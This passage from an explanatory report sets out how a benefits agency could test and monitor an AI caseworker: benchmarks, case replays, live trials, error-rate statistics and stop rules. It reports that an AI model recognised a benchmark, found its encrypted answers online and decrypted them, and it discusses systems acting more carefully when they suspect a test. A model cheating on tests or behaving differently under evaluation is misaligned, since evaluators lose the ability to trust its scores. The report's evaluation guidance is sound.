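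Nothing in the folders changed unless the agent changed it. This let the researchers attribute everything an agent did to the model and its instructions, but it also removed the letters, calls and deadlines that prompt most office work. The agents couldn't ask anyone a question either. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, they wrote in their reasoning that they needed an instruction, but the test had no way to credit them for asking, even though asking would have been right in Denise's claim.

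A model more capable than most of these ten may fail differently. In an extra experiment, the researchers told agents to look at the files and see what needed doing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on some of the unfinished business in 87% of these runs, far more often than the others, but in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records.

Kozachek and Srivastava's university used the test to choose an assistant for advising applicants. The university counted contradictions with the records as failures and selected Mistral Small, which had none. But Mistral Small produced anything in only 3.3% of the open-ended runs, so it had few chances to be wrong. A benefits agency using the same standard could choose a system that avoids misstating Denise's wages only because it doesn't process her claim.

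### What is hard to simulate

**Disputed facts.** Most simulated users tell the truth. In *FraudBench* (2026), however, a caller lies to a bank's agent to get it to do something unsafe, and the agent can succeed by refusing or transferring the call. A benefits version could have one model play Denise and another play her employer, with different accounts of the weekend shift. The evaluator would know the truth but should score the investigation separately from the result, because a careful official can still reach the wrong conclusion from misleading evidence. The test would also need honest claimants who sound unreliable, or it would reward an agent for distrusting everybody. With these changes, a simulation could test how an agent handles disputed facts fairly well.

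**Officials who disagree.** Every case in the benchmark *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) has several defensible outcomes. Its 40 cases depend on unclear phrases in Amazon's returns policy, such as the requirement that an item be unused. Combining the cases with ten customer personalities gave 400 scenarios. Four models all reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of them. People who read ten of the cases also disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible.

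The 4.2% agreement rate is less dramatic than it looks, because four models each picking at random from the same three outcomes would all agree 3.7% of the time (3 × (1/3)⁴). Two runs of the same model on the same scenario also matched only 28.6% to 69.5% of the time, depending on the model.

An evaluator can score such cases against the spread of expert decisions. Suppose ten officials decide the same file, and seven grant the claim while three refuse it. The system gets 0.7 for granting and 0.3 for refusing. A system that always grants averages 0.7, while one that grants at random seven times in ten averages 0.58 (0.7² + 0.3²). The score therefore favours treating identical claimants alike. Two officials picked at random from the ten would agree 53% of the time, and the evaluator can compare the system's score with that figure.

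This works only if the officials also give reasons, since the three who refused may have noticed something the other seven missed. It also takes a lot of staff time. At half an hour per file, ten officials who each decide 200 files would need 1,000 hours in total.

**Claimants who give up.** Borkakoty and colleagues let the simulated customer walk away, and record that as an outcome. The difficulty is knowing how often real people would. An evaluator without that information can still work out how much it matters. Suppose one system asks four questions and then decides 80% of claims correctly, while another asks 12 and gets 95% right. If a share q of claimants gives up at each question, the second system helps more people when:

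0.95 × (1 − q)¹² > 0.80 × (1 − q)⁴

This holds if q is below about 2.1%. Simulation can find that threshold, but q itself can come only from records of real claimants. An agency that knows roughly how many people abandon its online form at each page can tell whether its q is below the threshold.

In Shi and colleagues' benchmark, language models wrote the bank's documents from a single structured database, partly to avoid accidental contradictions. A benefits office, by contrast, may have a manual, a memo that overrides part of it, and a habit of not sending employers a second letter. A designer can plant contradictory memos and check whether the agent notices. Unwritten local habits are a bigger problem because they differ from office to office, so an agency can test for them only with its own staff and files.

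These benchmarks score the records as they stand when the conversation ends, so they miss harm that appears months later. If the agent enters the wrong start date for Denise's benefit, she might receive a demand for repayment ten months later. A simulator could move the calendar forward, change her income, run the next review and calculate the debt, but it can't establish whether the debt would make her lose her flat. To learn that, an agency has to follow real claimants for as long as the harm takes to appear.

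According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, Anthropic found that the model suspected it was being tested because a question in a web-search benchmark was oddly structured. The model identified the benchmark, found a copy of the encrypted answers online and decrypted all 1,266 of them. An agency can prevent this kind of cheating by keeping its test files private and offline.

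A system that takes more care when it suspects a test is harder to evaluate. An evaluator can run each file in two versions, one realistic and one with obvious signs of a test, such as a claimant called Test Person 7. If the system asks more questions in the second version, its scores on artificial files are too high. If it behaves the same way in both, it may still have recognised the realistic version as a test. Mixing test files into ordinary work would help, but the files may still contain clues the evaluator hasn't noticed.

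### What benchmarks are good for

Simulations take up less of people's time than studies with real officials. Magesh and colleagues needed eight officials and six reviewers to produce and compare 788 drafts in Colorado. Li and colleagues ran 1,680 simulated conversations without taking up any claimant's or official's time. An agency can also repeat a simulation whenever a supplier changes its model, and the AI's mistakes don't stop anyone's benefit, even if it makes thousands of them.

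Benchmarks also let agencies compare systems on the same tasks. The UK AI Security Institute includes Sierra's banking tasks in a public library of tests, so an agency doesn't have to rely on the score a supplier reports. The comparison is fair only if the settings match. The library offers several ways for the AI agent to search the bank's documents, and Seshadri and colleagues found that changing the simulated customer can move a score by nine points.

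A benchmark is also better for ruling a system out than for approving it. Suppose an agency wants a system that asks for a missing fact at least 95% of the time, and a candidate does so in 40 of 50 simulated calls. A system that met the standard would score that low in fewer than one in a thousand such tests. Real calls are usually messier, so the agency has good reason to reject the candidate without trying it on claimants. A perfect score would be much weaker evidence that the candidate meets the standard. A system that fails 6% of the time would still get all 50 calls right about one time in 20 (0.94⁵⁰), and real callers may differ from the simulated ones.

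A flawed test can also cause a bad score, as the 24 faulty airline tasks showed. Somebody should read the ten failed calls before rejecting the system. If the simulated claimant had already volunteered the missing fact in eight of them, the system had no reason to ask for it.

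## How could an agency put together an evaluation from its own cases?

An agency's closed files are full of half-answered letters, contradictory memos and local habits that are hard to invent for a simulation. American agencies also have staff who already grade casework, and much of their method would work on an AI caseworker.

### How agencies grade human caseworkers

The Department of Labor's *Revised Employment and Training (ET) Handbook No. 301, UI Performs* (2012) replaced the 2005 handbook but kept the 100-point score sheet for decisions like Denise's. Every quarter, a state that makes at least 100,000 nonmonetary determinations a year draws a random sample of at least 100. States that make fewer draw at least 60. Half the cases in a sample concern how someone left a job, and the rest concern other matters, such as whether they are looking for work. Two experts score each file without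 seeing each other's marks. If they can't agree, a third scores it independently, and the official score is the one that two of the three accept. At least once a year, the team must include an expert from another state and one from the federal government.

A determination passes with 95 or 100 points, and 75% of those reviewed must pass. The Department of Labor is strict about missing facts. If Denise's caseworker never told her about the weekend shift, the mark for claimant information falls from 15 to 10. The mark for applying the law then can't exceed 30 out of 45, because reviewers can't tell whether the decision was right without her answer. The total is at most 80, so the determination fails even if the outcome was correct. The department's *Nonmonetary Determination Quality Data Collection Instrument* (2019) deducts only five points for an inadequate notice, so an otherwise perfect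 determination still passes.

The Social Security Administration checks disability decisions in two main ways. Each quarter, it reviews a random sample of about 70 grants and 70 denials from every state. It publishes each state's accuracy with a margin of error, mainly counting errors that would reverse the result. It also has to check at least half of all grants before they take effect, using a predictive model to choose from those most likely to be wrong, according to its *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026). Similar checks on denials are optional. States must correct the mistakes those checks find, but the mistakes don't lower their accuracy scores.

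An agency has a financial reason to check grants first, since a successful claimant typically receives around $270,000 in lifetime benefits, as Glaze and colleagues note. But an agency that copied only this part of the system would look hardest for the mistakes that cost it money. It also couldn't use the results as an error rate, because the model selects doubtful cases. An agency needs a random sample to measure how often an AI caseworker is wrong, and a targeted one to find more of its mistakes.

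### What carries over to an AI caseworker

The marks for gathering facts carry over well, because the Labor Department's definition of a reasonable attempt to get information is precise enough for software to apply. A request has to give a deadline and warn that, without a reply by then, the agency will decide using the information it already has. For phone calls and emails, the deadline must be at least two business days away. If nobody replies by the deadline, the agency has to try again.

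A caseworker who does all this gets full marks even if the information never arrives. That is fair to a busy official, but an AI caseworker could easily send every claimant two emails, decide against those who don't reply, and score 15 out of 15 each time. The agency should therefore also record how often claimants answer the AI's requests.

The handbook already has rules for automated determinations, written with simple questionnaires in mind. An official has to step in unless the facts lead to only one conclusion. The system must also confirm the claimant's answer, let them change it, and warn them that the answer raises an issue affecting their benefit. An evaluator can test each of these requirements. The facts of Denise's claim don't lead to only one conclusion, so a system that decides it alone breaks the first rule whichever way it decides.

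The Labor Department's panel of independent reviewers is worth copying too. The department needs a single official score, so its reviewers have to settle their differences. An agency building a test should also keep its reviewers' original answers, because they show where the law allows more than one result. Social Security's method suits a test less well. Its reviewers read the whole folder and then judge whether the existing determination complies with the rules (Social Security Administration, 2026), which makes them more likely to accept a plausible mistake.

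The human reviews would also miss faults that matter in an AI caseworker. The unemployment reviewers work only from existing records and don't contact claimants, according to the Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2019). Their sample leaves out people who gave up before a decision, as well as decisions that the agency reconsidered. Reviewers also don't give an official the same file repeatedly to see whether the answer changes.

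### Replaying closed cases

The safest first stage is a replay, in which the AI caseworker processes claims the agency has already closed. No claimant is at risk, and the agency can repeat the test after every change. Glaze and colleagues recommend giving developers a copy of real records for this kind of work, since mock records may be less complex.

If an agency scores a replay by how often the AI agrees with the original decisions, an AI that repeats past errors can score higher than a more accurate one. Suppose officials got 90% of the grant-or-deny decisions right. A system that is right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, will agree with them on only 86% of the files (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1), while a system that copies all their decisions, including the mistakes, will agree on 100%.

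Having several experts decide each case independently reduces this problem. If each expert is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority of three will be right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). The real gain will be smaller because people trained in the same office tend to make the same mistakes. At least one expert should therefore come from elsewhere. No expert should be given a case they originally decided, a precaution that Magesh and colleagues took in Colorado.

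The second problem is that the file holds only the answers to questions the earlier official asked, and adding more experts won't fix that. If nobody asked Denise about the weekend shift, none of the three experts will have her answer. If somebody did ask, the finished file gives the AI a hint it wouldn't have had at the time. The evaluator can avoid the hint by cutting the file back to Denise's first form and the employer's reply, then releasing each later answer only if the AI asks for it.

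Sometimes the AI will ask a question that nobody asked in the original case. The experts can judge whether it was a good question, but they can't know how the answer would have affected the decision. For a few dozen recent claims, staff could ring the claimant and the employer to get the answer. They should call within weeks, while people still remember what happened.

### From a hidden run to a live trial

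In the second stage, the AI works on new claims alongside human staff, who don't see its output. This shows whether the system can handle current claims, rules and missing documents, and how many cases it would refer. It can't show how staff would use the AI's drafts, or how claimants would respond to its questions, since nobody sends them the questions.

Reviewers might run 2,000 claims this way and find that the AI and the official disagree on 160. They should read all 160, plus a random sample of the other 1,840, since the AI and the official could have made the same mistake. If both were wrong in 2% of the 1,840, there would be about 37 such cases, and a sample of 200 would include about four of them.

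Some disagreements will show that an official wrongly refused someone. The agency should decide before the run starts how it will correct these refusals, because once it has read the files, it can't claim it didn't know about them.

The third stage is a limited live trial, in which the agency sends some claims through the AI caseworker and the rest through the usual process. The agency can then see for the first time whether real people answer the AI's questions, give up or appeal. Magesh and colleagues recommend that future studies also measure the number of rounds of questions and the time to a decision.

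The agency should assign claims at random, because staff who volunteer to use a tool may be better with software, or better at the job, than those who don't. Social Security began in early 2017 by letting some appeals staff use its draft-checking tool voluntarily. It expanded the tool's use after finding that the tool didn't slow down casework and that most users who answered a survey thought its feedback was accurate. Glaze and colleagues, who include the tool's creator, acknowledge that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited.

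If claims are randomly assigned and the same official handles some with the AI and some without it, the official may learn a useful question from the AI and ask it in every case, which would make the tool seem less helpful than it is. Randomly assigning whole offices avoids this but requires many offices. The trial also has to be large. If 10% of claimants normally give up before a decision and the AI reduces this to 8%, the agency needs roughly 3,200 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

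During the trial, an official should check every denial before it takes effect. The results will then apply only to the AI with that check in place, so an agency that later wants to remove the check will need another trial.

The fourth stage, monitoring after launch, can reveal slow changes and rare mistakes that a short trial would miss, but it can't easily show what caused them. If the AI grants fewer claims in March than in January, the system may have become worse, or more people with weak claims may have applied. The agency can tell which by continuing to send a random 5% of claims to officials working without AI. If their grant rate falls as well, the claims have probably changed. The sample also keeps some officials in practice at deciding claims.

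### A test set of 700 files

For the replay, an agency could assemble 700 files about people who quit their jobs. This design is hypothetical, but its numbers are small enough for experts to manage. Each part needs its own measure because each tests a different skill.

| Part | Files | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cases | 400: 300 people entitled to the benefit and 100 not | Wrongful denials among the 300 and wrongful awards among the 100 |
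| Written exceptions | 120: ten for each of 12 exemptions | Mistakes under each exemption, counted separately |
| Cases for a departure or referral | 60: 12 situations, each in five versions | How often the system decides, refers or refuses as its authority requires, and how often repeated runs differ |
| Incomplete files | 80: 40 claims, each with and without a decisive fact | How often it asks for the missing fact, and how often it asks a needless question when the file is complete |
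| Reopened decisions | 40 wrongful refusals, each tested with new evidence and with a repeated argument | Reversals after the evidence, minus reversals after the repetition |

The agency can plot a short departure curve from the five versions of each situation. For the reopened cases, it can use refusals that a tribunal overturned, and hold back the evidence that won the appeal until the AI has made its first decision. It should test the AI's notices separately, on readers.

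The agency shouldn't combine these results into one score, because a system could score well and still refuse Denise without ringing her. If it decided all 40 incomplete files without asking anything but handled every other file correctly, it would get 660 of 700 files right, or 94%.

If three experts spend half an hour on each file, the answer key will take 1,050 hours, or 30 weeks of one person's time. That is a lot for an agency with a backlog, but the agency can reuse most of the files until the law changes and replace some each year.

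### What a clean result shows

Suppose the AI caseworker makes no wrongful denials among the 300 routine claimants who are entitled to the benefit. If it wrongly refused 1% of such people, the chance of a clean result would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or just under 5%

If an AI caseworker makes no mistakes in 300 cases, the agency can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. When there are no mistakes, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this limit. One mistake in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

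In a state with 50,000 entitled claimants a year, a 1% error rate would still mean 500 wrongful denials. Yet requiring no mistakes in 300 cases would also reject some good systems. A system that wrongly refused only 0.5% of entitled people would fail that test 78% of the time. An agency that wants to accept such a system and reject worse ones needs more cases and a rule that allows a few mistakes.

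The calculation uses only entitled people because nobody else can be wrongly denied. If the agency had drawn 300 files at random and 210 of the claimants were entitled, finding no wrongful denials would support an upper limit of only about 1.4% on the wrongful denial rate. Running each file 20 times helps to measure consistency, but the 6,000 runs still cover only 300 claimants.

The 300 cases also have to be independent, and cases that share a rule are not. Suppose they cover 30 rules, with ten files for each. A system that misreads one rule may fail all ten of its files, so the last nine add little information about how many rules it misreads. A standard formula estimates how many independent cases the test is worth:

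Effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of files, m is the number of files per rule, and r measures how alike the results under one rule are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same).

| r | Effective number of cases | Upper limit on the error rate after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

A test with no mistakes can't show which row applies, because there are no mistakes to check for clustering. The agency could estimate r from an earlier version of the system that did make mistakes. Otherwise, it should assume a fairly high value, since language models have repeated the same mistake on every run. Files can also share evidence as well as a rule. If 40 claimants worked at the same warehouse, their files may all contain the same letter from the employer.

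### Rare exemptions and small groups

A random sample may include nobody who qualifies for a rare exemption, so the agency has to search its archive for people who do. Ten of their files would expose a system that always ignores the exemption, but a system that fails one person in ten has a 35% chance of getting all ten right (0.9¹⁰). Even if a system made no errors on 60 files, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 5%.

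Some exemptions are so rare that the agency has only eight files. Even if the system makes no errors on those, its true error rate could still be as high as 31%. Experts can write more versions of the files, changing one condition at a time, which will show whether the system applies the rule as written. Invented files are weaker evidence of how real claimants describe their circumstances, so officials should continue to decide claims for these exemptions. The extra work should be small because there will be few such claims.

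A random sample may also include too few people from small groups. If 2% of claimants speak Somali, a sample of 300 will include about six, and six correct decisions would be consistent with an error rate of up to 39%. Comparing groups takes even more files. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the system wrongly refuses 4% of one group and 2% of another, the agency needs about 1,140 entitled people from each.

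Running the same file in two versions takes much less work. Suppose the evaluator runs 300 files twice, changing only the claimant's name, and the decision differs in 12. In 10 of those, the version with the Somali name does worse. If the name made no difference, a split at least that uneven in either direction would happen only about 4% of the time. But this tests only the effect of a name and would miss a system that misunderstands translated letters, so the evaluator also needs real letters from Somali speakers.

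### Who decides what is good enough?

The calculations can show that an error rate is probably below 1%, but not whether 1% is acceptable. The White House budget office's memo on high-impact AI doesn't set a limit for benefit decisions. The human reviews are also a poor guide, since a state can meet the Labor Department's standard even if a quarter of its determinations fail. Those failures include poor fact-finding as well as wrong outcomes, so the failure rate isn't comparable to a rate of wrongful denials.

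A better starting point is to have officials decide the same 700 files and the same experts mark both sets of decisions. Suppose the officials wrongly refuse nine of the 300 entitled people, for nine unrelated reasons. The AI wrongly refuses only four, but all four had quit their jobs to move with a military spouse, so after launch it might refuse nearly everyone who quit for that reason. The agency therefore needs one limit on wrongful refusals for all claimants and another for each exemption.

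An AI caseworker can repeat a mistake thousands of times, which is a reason to require it to be far better than officials. But if staff are behind, a very strict limit will make claimants wait longer for human decisions that may be less accurate. Reasonable people will weigh these harms differently, so the head of the agency or the legislature should set the limits, not the supplier or the project team. They should first hear from claimants' representatives and frontline staff, then put the limits in writing before seeing any results, because a disappointing error rate of 3% may seem acceptable afterwards.

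Publishing the results would let outsiders challenge the limits. Social Security already publishes accuracy figures for each state, going back to 2007. An agency testing an AI caseworker could publish the number of files in each part, every kind of mistake, the margins of error and how often the experts disagreed. It should keep the files secret to protect claimants' privacy and stop suppliers from training systems on the answers. It should also publish failed tests, since a system that passes on the fifth attempt may have passed partly by luck.

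### When to stop and when to retest

The agency needs to retest on a schedule because the model can change without notice, and it should also retest after any change to the law or the connected software. Scheduled checks have a precedent in the oversight of human caseworkers. Under the Social Security Administration's regulations, in a copy archived in 2009, each state's accuracy is compared with a set threshold every quarter.

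Testing an AI system once a quarter may not be often enough. If the system fails a retest, every decision since the last test it passed is in doubt. At 2,000 decisions a week, an agency that tests quarterly might have to reopen 26,000 decisions, while one that tests weekly would have to reopen 2,000.

The agency also needs a rule for when to stop the system once it is making live decisions. Suppose reviewers check a random 100 of the AI's denials each week and normally find about one wrong. If the agency stops the system whenever they find five or more, it will have a false alarm in about one year in six. If the share of wrong denials jumps to 5%, the rule has a 56% chance of detecting the change in the first week and an 81% chance within two. A limit of four would detect it sooner but cause at least one false alarm in most years.

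Some errors should stop the system even if they happen only once. If a tribunal rules that the agency has misread the law, the AI should stop deciding claims that depend on that reading until somebody has checked the other claims it affects. If someone is told to pay money they never owed, further demands of the same kind should stop. Missing records are another reason to stop the system. The Labor Department treats a quarter's score as inconclusive if reviewers can't find the case material for more than 10% of either half of the sample. An agency could apply the same limit to AI decisions whose logs don't show the instructions, model version and documents used.

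The agency has to name a person who can stop the system without the project team's permission. The agency can often stop only part of the system, such as denials under one exemption. If it stops the whole system, it needs staff who can take over, or a backlog will build up as it did in Arkansas. If the remaining staff can decide only 600 of the 2,000 claims that arrive each week, the agency needs to work out beforehand which claimants to help first and how to get more staff.
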